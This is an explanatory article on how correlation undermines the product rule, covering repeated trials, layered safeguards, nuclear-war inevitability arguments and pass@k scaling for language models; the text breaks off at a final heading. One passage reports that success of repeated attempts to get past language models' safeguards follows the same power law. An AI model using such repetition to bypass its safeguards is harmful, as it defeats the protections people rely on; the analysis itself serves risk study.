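# Correlated trials and correlated safeguards: when repetition makes an event certain, and when layers of protection fail together

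## Two calculations that assume independence

Two events are independent when the outcome of one does not change the probability of the other. The probability that both occur is then the product of their separate probabilities. Two common arguments about risk rely on this multiplication. The first is that an event with any chance at all must happen if it gets enough opportunities. The second is that several imperfect protections, placed one behind another, make a system very safe.

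The first argument concerns trials. A trial is one occasion on which the event in question could happen: a year, an attempt, a query, a test run. If the event has probability p on each trial, it stays away on a single trial with probability 1 - p, and on n independent trials in a row with probability (1 - p)^n. The chance of at least one occurrence is the remainder:

P(at least one) = 1 - (1 - p)^n

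If an event has probability p = 0.01 on each trial, the formula 1 - (1 - p)^n gives a probability of 0.634 that it happens at least once in a hundred trials, and 0.99996 in a thousand. Raising 1 - p to the power n assumes independence: the event still has probability p on each trial, even if it hasn't happened on any earlier one.

The second argument concerns safeguards, or layers: protections in a set where harm follows only if every one of them fails. Engineers call the arrangement defence in depth. The joint failure probability is the probability that all the safeguards fail on the same occasion, and for k independent safeguards it is

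P(all fail) = p1 × p2 × ... × pk

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calculates the probability that an attack on an AI system succeeds by multiplying the probabilities that each layer misses it. This product shrinks quickly as layers are added. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare a single safety technique that fails with probability 0.01 to ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the ten fail independently, the probability that all of them fail is 0.0000000001. If they always fail together, it is 0.1, which is a billion times higher even though each technique is just as reliable, and nine of the ten add no protection.

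### Two trials with a correlation of 0.3

Real cases mostly lie between those extremes. Correlation, written rho, is the degree to which two yes-or-no outcomes occur together more often than independence predicts. It is 0 for independent outcomes and 1 for outcomes that always agree. *regcorr* (2026), a paper on a statistical software package, gives the conversion from a correlation to a joint probability:

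P(both) = p1 p2 + rho × √(p1(1 - p1) p2(1 - p2))

When the two probabilities are equal, this shortens to the form found in *Exchangeable Bernoulli distributions* (2021):

P(both) = p^2 + rho p(1 - p)

If p = 0.1 and rho = 0.3, the first term is 0.01, which is the probability that both events occur under independence. The second term is 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.027. The probability that both events occur is therefore 0.037, nearly four times the independent figure. Adding the two separate probabilities counts this overlap twice, so the probability that at least one event occurs is 0.1 + 0.1 - 0.037 = 0.163, compared with 0.19 under independence.

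The subtraction explains why the same correlation moves the two results in opposite directions. Each trial's probability stays at 0.1, so any increase in the probability of "both" lowers the probability of "at least one" by the same amount. Assuming independence therefore overstates the danger if the trials are two opportunities for a disaster (0.19 instead of 0.163), but understates it if they are two safeguards that must both fail (0.01 instead of 0.037).

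The second error is also much larger, and it grows as the events get rarer. Dividing the equal-probability formula by p^2 shows that correlation multiplies the joint probability by 1 + rho(1 - p)/p, so even a tiny rho can have a large effect when p is small. For example, *Identifiability of Contagion Components amid Environmental Fluctuations in Aggregated Default Counts* (Mori, 2026) reports a yearly default rate of 0.0014 for investment-grade companies between 1920 and 2023, and a correlation of only 0.0019 between pairs of companies. With these values, the formula implies that two given companies default in the same year about 2.4 times as often as independence predicts.

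However, a larger set of safeguards may not be independent even if every pair is. Suppose two fair coins are tossed. One safeguard fails when the first coin lands heads, another when the second lands heads, and a third when the coins match. Any two fail together a quarter of the time, as independence requires, so every pairwise correlation is 0. But all three also fail together a quarter of the time, when both coins land heads, while the product rule gives an eighth.

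### Where dependence comes from

The pair above, with p = 0.1 and rho = 0.3, could have come about in three quite different ways.

One outcome may influence the next. *Max-factor individual risk models with application to credit portfolios* (2014) gives the example of a firm that is another firm's largest customer, so one firm's default endangers the other. In the pair of trials, the chance of the event on the second trial rises to 0.37 if it occurs on the first and falls to 0.07 if it does not.

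Alternatively, all the outcomes may depend on the same unknown condition. Suppose the event is possible only with probability 10/37, about 0.27. If it is possible, each trial produces it independently with probability 0.37; if not, no trial ever does. An observer who doesn't know which is the case should give each trial a probability of 0.1, and will find a correlation of 0.3 between any two. Once the observer learns whether the event is possible, the dependence disappears. Credit models use the same construction. A factor such as the business cycle drives many defaults at once, and the defaults are independent once the model fixes that factor.

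Or one outside event may hit all of them. Let a power cut disable both safeguards with probability 1/31, about 0.032, and let each safeguard otherwise fail by itself with probability 0.07. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, writes the combined failure probability of two such barriers as

q_cc + (1 - q_cc) q1 q2

where q_cc is the probability of the event that defeats both, and q1 and q2 are the failure probabilities that remain without it. The numbers here give 0.032 + 0.968 × 0.0049 = 0.037. Almost all of the joint failure probability comes from the power cut, although the power cut accounts for only about a third of each safeguard's own failures. (Reliability engineers express that share as a beta factor, which matters for the emergency power at Fukushima Daiichi.)

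A common cause is a single condition that makes several trials or safeguards turn out the same way. The term covers the unknown condition and the outside event, but not the influence of one outcome on the next. Formally, the outside event is an extreme shared condition under which failure is certain, but it deserves separate treatment because it behaves differently when there are more than two trials or safeguards.

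The table below extends each mechanism to more trials and safeguards. Each trial directly influences only the next one, and the outside event affects either the whole set or none of it.

| | Independent | Each outcome influences the next | Shared unknown condition | One outside event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one in 2 trials | 0.19 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.163 |
| At least one in 10 trials | 0.651 | 0.532 | 0.268 | 0.532 |
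| At least one in 100 trials | 0.99997 | 0.9993 | 0.270 | 0.9993 |
| All of 2 safeguards fail | 0.01 | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| All of 3 safeguards fail | 0.001 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.033 |
| All of 10 safeguards fail | 0.0000000001 | 0.000013 | 0.000013 | 0.032 |

Knowing only that p is 0.1 and rho is 0.3 is enough to calculate the rows for two trials and two safeguards, but not the other rows. With a hundred trials, the chance of at least one occurrence is 0.27 under the unknown condition and almost 1 under the other mechanisms. With ten safeguards, the probability that all of them fail is 0.032 under the outside event, and adding an eleventh safeguard exposed to the same power cut would hardly change it.

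So the source of the dependence matters, and it is hard to identify from a record of outcomes. Company defaults, for example, cluster in time. *Common Failings* (Das, Duffie and colleagues, 2007) examined 495 defaults among 2,770 American non-financial firms between 1979 and 2004. Its model gave every firm a default intensity, meaning its rate of default at each moment, based on the firm's finances and share price, the Treasury bill rate and the stock market. If those factors explained all of the clustering, defaults would be independent once the intensities were fixed. To test this, the researchers divided the calendar into stretches in which the model expected equal numbers of defaults, so the stretches were long in calm periods and short in bad ones. Under independence, the number of defaults would have varied from stretch to stretch as counts of independent events do, but the defaults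 were more clustered than that.

Contagion from firm to firm would produce such an excess, as would a hidden condition common to many firms, which the credit literature calls frailty. For example, the collapses of Enron and WorldCom revealed accounting irregularities that other companies might have shared. That news could raise the estimated risk of those companies even if none of them had lost a customer or a loan. Das and colleagues could not rule out a third explanation, that their model lacked an observable factor. They found mild evidence that growth in industrial production was such a factor, but adding it did not remove the excess.

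Mori had more than a century of default data, but only as yearly totals. A model with a common economic factor and no contagion fitted those totals better than either of two models built on contagion alone. Mori points out that this is weaker evidence than it appears, because that model gives exactly the same distribution of totals as one in which the default probability merely varies from year to year. When he allowed for that variation first and then added contagion, the fit still improved for speculative-grade companies, but the evidence was weaker for investment-grade companies. If 104 years of default counts only partly distinguish the mechanisms, the record of an event that has happened at most once cannot distinguish them at all, and choosing between them requires knowledge of how the event would come about.

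### A non-zero chance and an eventual certainty

The 0.27 in the table is the probability of an event that has a chance of 0.1 on every trial and yet, most probably, never happens. The hazard, written h, explains how this is possible. It is the probability that the event happens on the next trial, given that it has not happened yet. Whatever the dependence between trials,

P(at least one) = 1 - (1 - h1)(1 - h2) ... (1 - hn)

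where h1 is the hazard on the first trial, h2 on the second, and so on. The familiar formula is the special case in which the hazard stays at p for ever.

When each outcome influences the next, the hazard in the example is 0.1 on the first trial and 0.07 on all later ones. The event takes longer to happen, but it is still certain to happen eventually if the trials continue. Under the unknown condition, the hazard also drops to 0.07 after one trial without the event, but it then keeps falling, because each further trial without the event is evidence that the event was impossible from the start. After ten such trials, the hazard is 0.0013. Each additional trial adds less to the total probability of the event, which never exceeds 0.27.

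"It has a non-zero chance" is therefore a claim about one trial, based on what the speaker knows. "It will eventually happen" is a claim about the whole series of hazards, and it holds only if they don't shrink too fast. The exact form of that condition matters for whether nuclear war is certain. Suppose one key on a ring of ten opens a door. A key picked at random has one chance in ten of working on the first attempt, whatever the person does next. Someone who tries that same key a thousand times still has one chance in ten of getting in, while someone who tries each key in turn gets in by the tenth attempt, because every wrong key raises the hazard for the next.

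### Three layers and three independent layers

A similar gap separates the claim "we have three layers" from the claim "we have three independent layers." Suppose that each layer fails with probability 0.1. Under the first claim, the probability that all three fail together could be anywhere from 0, if their weaknesses never coincide, to 0.1, if they always do. Under the second, it is 0.001. Testing each layer by itself cannot establish independence, because such tests measure only the separate failure probabilities, not how often the layers fail on the same occasion.

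Sakharov makes this distinction, between redundancy and independence, for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. Redundancy means that more than one element can do the job. Independence also requires that the failure of one element does not substantially raise the probability that another fails when needed. Two redundant barriers may depend on the same sensor, power supply, software process or maintenance procedure. Diversity, which means using barriers that work on different physical principles, makes some common causes less likely to defeat them all, but it does not guarantee independence. The accelerator's monitoring systems measure quite different quantities, yet several of them may still rely on the same equipment to dump the beam. An engineer who wants to use the product rule has to trace each protection path to its end and look for shared parts.

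*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that build, defend and attack software, says that defence in depth relies on independence between layers. A fourth layer that shares its main weakness with the other three adds little independent protection, however well it performs in its own tests.

Eight cases, from the yearly odds of nuclear war to the AI agent incidents of 2026, test how well the two calculations hold when trials or safeguards are correlated. The cases with repeated trials show whether correlation delays an event or can prevent it altogether. Those with layered safeguards show how much higher a common cause makes the probability of joint failure than the product of the individual failure probabilities.

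## Is nuclear war a mathematical certainty?

People have applied the first of the two calculations to nuclear war since at least 1960. They treat each year as a trial with a small but nonzero chance of war, and conclude that war is certain to happen eventually.

C. P. Snow, a British novelist who had trained as a scientist, made an early version of this argument in *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*. He wrote that if enough states made enough nuclear weapons, some of the weapons would blow up through accident, folly or madness, and that scientists knew this "with the certainty of statistical truth". If the powers agreed to restrict nuclear arms, beginning with a ban on tests, he thought the world would face a finite risk. If they did not, he thought it certain that the arms race would accelerate, that China and several other states would have bombs within six years, and that some of those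 bombs would go off within ten. *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022), an article in The Strategist by the political scientist Joseph Nye, reports Snow as concluding that nuclear war within a decade was "a mathematical certainty". This omits Snow's condition that the powers fail to restrict nuclear arms, and it substitutes nuclear war for his prediction that some bombs would explode.

The economist Kenneth Boulding argued that nuclear war is certain to happen eventually, without saying by when. *The probability of nuclear war, the philosophy of time* (1988), a research note whose author heard him present the argument in 1972, reports that it has two steps. First, anyone who admits that a major nuclear exchange is possible must assign it a positive probability, however small. Second, assigning it a positive probability appears to concede that it will happen at some time, under some conditions.

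Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer best known for co-inventing public-key cryptography, offered a proof that nuclear war is inevitable in *On the Inevitability and Prevention of Nuclear War* (1985). He divided the possible conditions of the world into two states, global war and "armed defense", which covers everything else, including limited wars. Before nuclear weapons, the world could enter global war and leave it again, as it did in 1914 and 1918. Hellman assumed that the world could not leave a global nuclear war. Mathematicians call such a state absorbing. If the world has some chance of entering it every year and no chance of leaving, he argued, the world must end up there.

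Hellman compared this to Russian roulette. With one bullet in six chambers and a fresh spin before each pull, the player has a 66.5% chance of dying within six pulls and a 97.4% chance within twenty. In a later essay, *Nuclear War*, he gave the revolver 600 chambers. The player can expect to live a hundred times as long, but still dies eventually if he keeps playing. Hellman concluded that freezing or halving the nuclear arsenals would only add chambers to the gun, and that even scrapping every weapon would not be enough, because people would still know how to build new ones.

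### Nye's loaded dice

Nye replies that human interactions are more like loaded dice than coin flips, because one throw can change the odds on the next. In 1962, the Soviet Union's deployment of nuclear missiles in Cuba brought the superpowers close to war. Nye thinks war was less likely in 1963 because it had been more likely the year before. He grants that a purely accidental war might fit the coin-flip model, but he thinks such wars are rare and might stay limited.

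He also distrusts very long extrapolations, since so much can change in the meantime. His example is a 1% chance of war in 40 years, which he says becomes 99% after 8,000 years. (Compounding 1% over 200 such periods actually gives 87%.)

Nye is right that the years are not independent, but dependence alone does not make war avoidable. When each outcome influences only the next one, as in the earlier example, the event takes longer to happen but remains certain. Likewise, a safer 1963 delays a war, but it can help prevent one altogether only if the following decades stay safer too. If the lesson of a crisis fades with time, much as the dependence between floods does, each crisis is followed by a few safer years, and then the risk returns to its old level.

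Hellman also accepts that some years are more dangerous than others. He estimates in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably contained more than 10% of the total risk over the 66 years since 1955, although it made up only 0.13% of the time. The two men therefore agree that the hazard varies, but disagree about how it changes in the long run.

### The sum of the hazards

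If h1 is the hazard of war in the first year, h2 in the second, and so on, the earlier formula gives

P(no war by year n) = (1 - h1)(1 - h2) ... (1 - hn)

If the crisis of 1962 made 1963 safer, the hazard for 1963 is lower, and the formula needs no further correction for dependence.

The sum of the hazards determines whether the product shrinks to zero as n grows, in which case war is certain, or settles at a positive number, which is the probability that war never happens.

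Suppose first that the sum h1 + h2 + h3 + ... grows without limit. For any h between 0 and 1, the number 1 - h is no larger than e^(-h), where e is about 2.718. Applying this to every factor gives

P(no war by year n) ≤ e^(-(h1 + h2 + ... + hn))

and the right-hand side goes to zero as the sum grows.

Suppose instead that the sum is finite. Then from some year onwards, the remaining hazards add up to less than one half. The probability of war in those years is at most the sum of their hazards, so a world that reaches that year without a war has at least an even chance of never having one. The probability of reaching that year without a war is also positive, because only finitely many years come before it and none has a hazard of 1. The probability that war never happens is the product of these two probabilities, so it is positive too.

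So if every hazard is below 1, war is certain exactly when the hazards sum to infinity.

War is certain to happen eventually if its hazard stays above some fixed floor, even one in a million a year, because the yearly hazards then add up to infinity if the years go on for ever. Hellman wrote that war is inevitable as long as its probability stays above zero, even if that probability varies with time. But if the hazard is 1% in the first year, a quarter of 1% in the second, a ninth of 1% in the third, and so on, it never reaches zero, yet the hazards add up to only 1.64%, and the total probability of war cannot exceed that.

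The hazards can also sum to infinity without any floor. Suppose the hazard is 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third, and so on. War is then certain to happen eventually, but the probability that it has happened takes roughly 10^30 years to reach 50%, which is too long for the certainty to matter to anyone.

### The Borel-Cantelli lemmas

The two Borel–Cantelli lemmas, standard results on infinite sequences of events, appear to settle the same question. Let the events have probabilities p1, p2, p3 and so on.

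- First lemma: if the probabilities have a finite sum, the probability that infinitely many of the events happen is 0. This holds whether or not the events are independent.
- Second lemma: if the probabilities sum to infinity and the events are independent, the probability that infinitely many of them happen is 1.

The second lemma resembles the inevitability argument, since any fixed probability of war, repeated every year, sums to infinity. But the lemma uses the probability of each event as judged at the start, before anyone knows how the earlier trials went, rather than a hazard. The proof multiplies the factors 1 - p1, 1 - p2 and so on to find the chance that none of the events happens, which is valid only if the events are independent.

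When events aren't independent, their probabilities can add up to infinity even though probably none of them will happen. For example, suppose a number U is drawn once, at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. For each n from 100 onwards, let event n be "U is below 1/n". Event n has probability 1/n, and the sum 1/100 + 1/101 + 1/102 + ... grows without limit. But if U is 0.01 or more, none of the events happens, because 1/n is never larger than 0.01. The chance that any of them happens is therefore 1%.

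Summing the hazards gives the right answer here. The hazard on the first trial is 1%. If the event does not happen on that trial, U must be at least 0.01, so every later hazard is zero and the hazards sum to 0.01. The French mathematician Paul Lévy extended the lemma to trials that are not independent by replacing each probability with the probability given everything that happened earlier.

Boulding's second step runs into the same difficulty. Someone who cannot exclude nuclear war might give every future year the same positive probability, and those probabilities do sum to infinity. But part of the doubt may concern whether nuclear deterrence can fail at all. All the years then share one unknown condition, and the total probability of war can never exceed the probability that deterrence can fail. (The same kind of limit kept the total at 0.27 in the earlier example.)

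### Three paths that start at 1% a year

Several estimates of the present hazard are near 1% a year. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, combined several perspectives to estimate a hazard of about 1.1% a year for any nuclear war and 0.38% for one between the United States and Russia. Hellman (2020), in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, reached 1% by rejecting 10% and 0.1%. If the hazard had been 10% a year, the world would have had less than one chance in 500 of getting through the previous sixty years. A hazard of 0.1% would mean that present policies could continue for about 1,000 years before a full-scale nuclear war, which he thinks is too optimistic. His 1% is an order-of-magnitude estimate, covering anything from 0.3% to 3%.

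If the hazard of nuclear war is 1% this year, the long-run risk depends on how the hazard changes in later years. The simplest assumption is that it stays at 1%, in which case the chance of no war in 100 years is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

Nye's article ends with a different scenario from Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. Garwin supposed that the hazard is 1% this year and that people cut it each year to 80% of the previous year's level. The yearly hazards are then 1%, 0.8%, 0.64% and so on, which add up to 0.01/(1 - 0.8) = 0.05, or 5%. Multiplying the yearly probabilities of avoiding war gives a 95.1% probability that war never happens, so the exact probability of war, for all time, is 4.9%.

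A third path starts from ignorance. Suppose that war has the same probability p every year, but nobody knows what p is. One common way to express such doubt is a Beta(1, 99) distribution, which gives each possible value of p the weight 99(1 - p)^98. Low values are more plausible than high ones, and the average is 1%. For a known p, the chance of N years without war would be (1 - p)^N. Averaging this over the distribution gives

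P(no war in N years) = 99/(99 + N)

Statisticians call the yearly outcomes in such a model exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't affect their joint probability. They are not independent, because each year without war is evidence that p is low. After N such years, the probability of war in the next year is 1/(100 + N).

| | Constant 1% | Cut to 80% each year | Unknown fixed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
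| No war after 10 years | 90% | 96% | 91% |
| No war after 100 years | 37% | 95% | 50% |
| No war after 1,000 years | 0.004% | 95% | 9% |
| No war ever | 0 | 95% | 0 |
| Hazard after 100 years without war | 1% | 0.0000000002% | 0.5% |

All three paths look much the same for the first decade, so no one could tell them apart from a record of those ten years, even though they differ enormously after a thousand years.

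When the rate p is unknown, the hazard falls over time, but too slowly for its sum to be finite. War therefore remains certain, even though the average wait for it is infinite. This is because any positive p makes war certain eventually, and the Beta distribution gives no weight to a p of exactly zero. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that p is zero would also have to accept a 20% chance that war never happens.

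This model is also a criticism of the way people usually extrapolate forecasts. A forecaster who puts the chance of war at 1% this year, and then compounds it as if for a coin, is committed to the same 1% even after a million years of peace. A forecaster who is unsure of the rate should expect to revise it. The difference is large enough to matter within a century. A constant hazard of about 1.4% a year gives a 76% chance of war in 100 years, while an exchangeable model with realistic inputs of the same kind gives 57%. At 5% a year, the chance of getting through a century without war is 0.6% if the hazard is constant, but 16% if 5% is only the average of a Beta(1, 19) distribution. (The same averaging matters when a language model's success rate differs from problem to problem.)

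### Which reductions are enough

*The Probability of Nuclear War* (Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues, 1989) analyses Garwin's kind of path for any starting probability and any yearly reduction. If the yearly probability of war falls by a constant proportion, the eventual probability of war stays below 1, whatever the starting value. The eventual probability is 1 if there is no reduction, or if the proportional reduction itself shrinks at a constant rate.

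That last case is easy to mistake for success because the hazard falls every year. Suppose a hazard of 1% a year falls by 20% in the first year, 16% in the second, 12.8% in the third, and so on, with each percentage cut four-fifths of the one before. The hazard levels off at about 0.35% a year, and because it never goes below that, war is eventually certain.

Avenhaus and colleagues also found that the reduction factor matters more than the starting probability. This is because the hazards add up to h1/(1 - r) if the hazard starts at h1 and each year's value is r times the previous one. Halving the starting hazard halves the sum, but cutting the hazard by 20% a year instead of 1% divides the sum by twenty. With a starting hazard of 1%, cuts of 1% a year give a 63% chance of eventual war, compared with 4.9% on Garwin's path.

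Even halving the risk of nuclear war every year would never bring it to zero, as advocates of abolition object in Nye's account. But if the annual risk started at 1%, the total probability of war for all time would be about 2%.

### A falling risk and a revised belief

The hazard falls on Garwin's path because people make each year safer than the one before. It also falls in the model with an unknown rate, but there the actual danger stays the same and only the estimate of it falls.

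Suppose a thousand worlds each have a fixed annual probability of nuclear war, p, drawn from the Beta(1, 99) distribution, which has a mean of 1%. The most dangerous worlds tend to have their wars early, so those still at peace after a century are mostly the ones where p was low all along. Their average p is 0.5%, although none of them has become safer. Someone living in one of these worlds should lower her estimate of p for the past century as well as the next.

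The Cuban crisis is a real example. President Kennedy put the chance of war at between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put it at 1%. Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, gave the two opinions equal weight and started from 21.3%. He lowered his estimate to 11.5% because the crisis passed without war or a major military provocation. He then lowered it to 7.5% because the other crises of the Cold War, which he assumed were together as dangerous as one more Cuban crisis, also passed without nuclear war. All three figures are estimates of the danger of the same events in October 1962, which did not become less dangerous afterwards.

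New evidence can also raise an estimate, even when no war has happened. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, although he had no hard evidence for this. Lundgren counts the incident as a mistake by the Soviet command structure that only Petrov's breach of procedure corrected. On that basis, he puts the probability that a mishap would have caused a nuclear war during the Cold War at 34.9%, compared with 14.6% if the incident is left out. Lundgren admits one could argue that Petrov was simply doing his job properly, in which case the higher figure would fall substantially. His overall estimate for the 44 years of the Cold War, 44.3% or about 1.3% a year, therefore depends heavily on how one interprets this incident.

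Hellman similarly argues that years without nuclear war are good evidence of safety only if they were also free of near misses. He compares each year to a tossed coin that may fall flat at once or teeter on its edge first, and a count of years without war ignores the teetering. The same applies to flights without a crash. The supersonic airliner Concorde had no fatal crash until July 2000, so anyone who counted only crashes would have rated it safer after every flight. But its tyres had been failing at ten to a hundred times the rate of those on subsonic aircraft, and more than a tenth of the failures had punctured a fuel tank. The crash in 2000 began with the same two steps, a tyre failure and a punctured tank.

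### What would have to keep the hazard falling

Hellman concedes that the hazard varied in the past, but he calls a constant rate "perhaps the only one possible" for forecasting, because nobody can tell when the next dangerous period will come. This doesn't prove that the hazard will stay constant. But it would need a cause to fall towards zero, and the mathematics of Garwin's path doesn't include one.

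This path would be extremely hard to follow, because the nuclear-armed states would have to cut the remaining danger by a fifth every year and never let it rise again. After ten years, the hazard would be about 0.1% a year. After 62 years, it would be one in 100 million a year, which Hellman gives as roughly the probability that an extinction-level asteroid hits the Earth in a given year.

Suppose the cuts continue until the hazard reaches 0.01% a year and then stop. War is certain in the long run, because the hazard stays at that level, but the probability of war in the first century is still under 6%, compared with just under 5% if the cuts had continued. Nearly 99% of the total hazard on Garwin's path comes in the first twenty years, so for people alive today, the speed of the early reductions matters far more than whether the hazard ever reaches zero.

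Recent estimates, however, suggest that the risk is rising. Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, judged that the world had been playing nuclear roulette about once every fifteen years before Russia invaded Ukraine, and once a year during the war. The Nobel laureate physicist David Gross thinks the annual risk is rising from 1% to about 2%, according to Scientific American's *Why game theory could be critical in a nuclear war*. He concludes that humanity has a "half-life" of around 35 years. A constant 2% annual risk does leave a 49% chance of no nuclear war after 35 years, but his conclusion assumes that the risk will stay at 2% and that nuclear war would mean extinction. NDTV reports his concern that nuclear arms treaties have vanished. These are expert judgements of a hazard that nobody can measure directly, but they give little support to the hope that it is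 falling by itself.

A few governments control most of what could lower the annual risk of nuclear war. Hellman cites proposals by William Perry, a former US defence secretary, and Tom Collina. Among other things, they want the United States to end the president's sole authority to launch a nuclear attack, rule out launching on a mere warning of incoming missiles, and retire its land-based intercontinental missiles. Other security experts think such changes would increase the risk. Hellman thinks whether they are wise depends partly on how high the risk is now, since a step that would be dangerous at 0.0001% a year might be highly desirable at 1%.

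Abolition divides the two sides more deeply. When a United Nations treaty banning nuclear weapons entered into force in 2021, none of the nine nuclear-armed states was among its 86 signatories. Nye warns that a state that disarmed alone could embolden aggressors and so raise the hazard. He favours reducing the risk in the near term and relying less on nuclear weapons over time. The Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Appeal Nuclear Disarmament* (2026) describes a set of policy recommendations to governments, building on a 2024 declaration signed by 104 laureates. The signatories can press for a lower hazard, but governments would have to act to achieve it.

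Hellman's own remedy is a third state, a "world beyond war", which he also takes to be absorbing, meaning that the world never leaves it. The armed world can then end in either war or permanent peace. If each year brings a 1% chance of global war and a 4% chance of permanent peace, war comes first with probability 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. The longer the world goes without war, the more likely it is to have already reached permanent peace, so the hazard of war in future years, as judged from today, falls towards zero fast enough to have a finite sum.

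Hellman's remedy depends on the peaceful world being permanent, yet he and Nye agree that people will not forget how to build nuclear weapons. If that world had even a small fixed chance each year of returning to the armed one, Hellman's proof would apply to his own remedy, and war would again be certain. To avoid this, the yearly chance of a relapse would also have to keep shrinking, fast enough that the chances for all future years add up to a finite number.

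## Repeated attempts by a language model at the same problem

Researchers can measure the effect of repetition directly with a language model, because it can attempt the same problem thousands of times, whereas the argument about nuclear war rests on a single history. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and picks each token partly at random. Two attempts therefore usually differ, and one may be right where the other is wrong.

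The usual measure of success over several attempts is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 - (1 - p)^k.

Researchers don't know p, so they estimate pass@k from a larger number of attempts, n. If c of these are correct, the estimate is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that include at least one correct answer:

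1 - (n - c choose k) / (n choose k)

If one of ten attempts is correct, half of all possible groups of five include it, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%. Substituting the observed success rate of 0.1 for p in 1 − (1 − p)^5 gives 41%. This shortcut underestimates pass@5 on average.

### Exponential on each problem, a power law on average

On a single problem, each further attempt multiplies the probability of failure by 1 - p. This is exponential decay, and one might expect the average over a set of problems to decay in the same way. But when Brown and colleagues, in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), had models make 10,000 independent attempts at each problem, the average success rate followed a different rule:

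-log(average pass@k) ≈ a k^(-b)

Here log is the natural logarithm, and a and b are constants for a given model and set of problems. If x is the fraction of problems still unsolved, the left-hand side is -log(1 - x), which is close to x when the model solves most of the problems. The right-hand side is a power law, so each tenfold increase in the number of attempts multiplies it by the same factor. If b is 0.37, a model that has made 1,000 attempts at each problem needs another 9,000 at each to cut the unsolved fraction by 57%. On a single problem with p = 0.1, eight more attempts cut the probability of failure by the same percentage.

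Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, looked for the origin of this power law. They used Brown's data for Pythia, a family of open language models, on 128 mathematics problems from the MATH collection. The negative log of the success rate fell exponentially on each problem, as the formula for pass@k predicts, while the negative log of the average success rate fell as a power law. For the largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters, a is 4.113 and b is 0.370. The fitted curve gives an average success rate of 1.6% for one attempt, 47% for 100 and 87% for 10,000. For the smallest, with 70 million parameters, b is 0.194, and the curve reaches 26% after 10,000 attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues found the same exponential fall on individual problems and power law in the average in most of the data they examined on repeated attempts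 to get past models' safeguards.

### A hundred attempts at one problem

The explanation is that attempts are independent once the problem is fixed, but they all share its difficulty. Someone who doesn't know how hard a problem is should lower her estimate of p after each failure, just as a year of peace lowers the estimated risk when the rate of nuclear war is unknown. (Shared difficulty also makes independently written programs fail on the same inputs.)

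Suppose a model succeeds with probability 0.1 on each attempt at 90% of the problems in a set, with probability 0.001 at another 9%, and never at the remaining 1%. Its average success rate on a single attempt is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.09 × 0.001, or about 9%. The table gives the percentage of all the problems that remain unsolved. The last column is calculated as if every problem had the average success rate.

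| Attempts per problem | Unsolved with p = 0.1 | Unsolved with p = 0.001 | Unsolved with p = 0 | All unsolved | Prediction from the average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 9.0% | 1% | 91% | 91% |
| 10 | 31% | 8.9% | 1% | 41% | 39% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 8.1% | 1% | 9.1% | 0.008% |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 3.3% | 1% | 4.3% | almost 0 |
| 10,000 | almost 0 | 0.0004% | 1% | 1.0% | almost 0 |

The average success rate predicts the results of the first ten attempts fairly well. After a hundred attempts, its prediction is off by a factor of more than a thousand, because the model has solved nearly all the problems with p = 0.1 and the remaining ones are much harder. The model solves almost all the problems with p = 0.001 within 10,000 attempts, but it never solves those with p = 0, which make up 1% of the set.

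It takes very little correlation to produce this error. For two attempts at the same randomly chosen problem,

rho = (variance of p) / (m(1 - m))

where m is the average success rate. In the example, rho is only 0.011. The effective number of trials, meaning the number of independent trials that would give the same chance of at least one success, is about 25 for a hundred attempts. It never exceeds 49, even for a million.

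The figure of 0.008% is the probability that the model fails all of a hundred problems drawn at random, with one attempt at each. It does not apply to a hundred attempts at the same problem.

A model that starts afresh on each attempt learns nothing from its failures. People do learn, but Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019) found in *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* that grant applicants and start-up founders had more very long runs of failure than they would have if their attempts were independent, even though their later attempts tended to be better than their first.

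### The density of problems near zero

Problems in a real set vary in difficulty, so Schaeffer and colleagues describe them with a density, f(p), where p is the chance that a single attempt solves a problem. The share of problems with success rates in a narrow interval is f(p) times the width of the interval. After k attempts, the average fraction unsolved is the integral of (1 - p)^k f(p) from p = 0 to p = 1. When k is large, (1 - p)^k is tiny unless p is around 1/k or smaller, so the average depends almost entirely on the density near p = 0.

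Schaeffer and colleagues prove that if f(p) behaves like C p^(b-1) near p = 0, with C and b positive, then for large k

-log(average pass@k) ≈ C Γ(b) k^(-b)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. To derive the power k^(-b), we can approximate (1 - p)^k by e^(-kp), since the two are nearly equal when p is small, and substitute u = kp. The integral of C p^(b-1) e^(-kp) then becomes C k^(-b) times the integral of u^(b-1) e^(-u), and the last integral is the definition of Γ(b).

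They also prove the converse. If the negative log of the average success rate over k attempts behaves like A k^(-b) for large k, then, under mild regularity conditions, the density of single-attempt success rates p must behave like (A/Γ(b)) p^(b-1) near zero. A power law therefore requires a particular concentration of very hard problems. If all single-attempt success rates between 0 and 1 are equally common, b is 1 and the unsolved fraction is exactly 1/(k + 1). For the largest Pythia model, b = 0.37 implies a density that grows like p^(-0.63) as p approaches zero, so very hard problems are much more common than in the uniform case. If every problem had a single-attempt success rate above some fixed positive value, the unsolved fraction would eventually decay exponentially rather than as a power law.

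### Forecasting the exponent from single attempts

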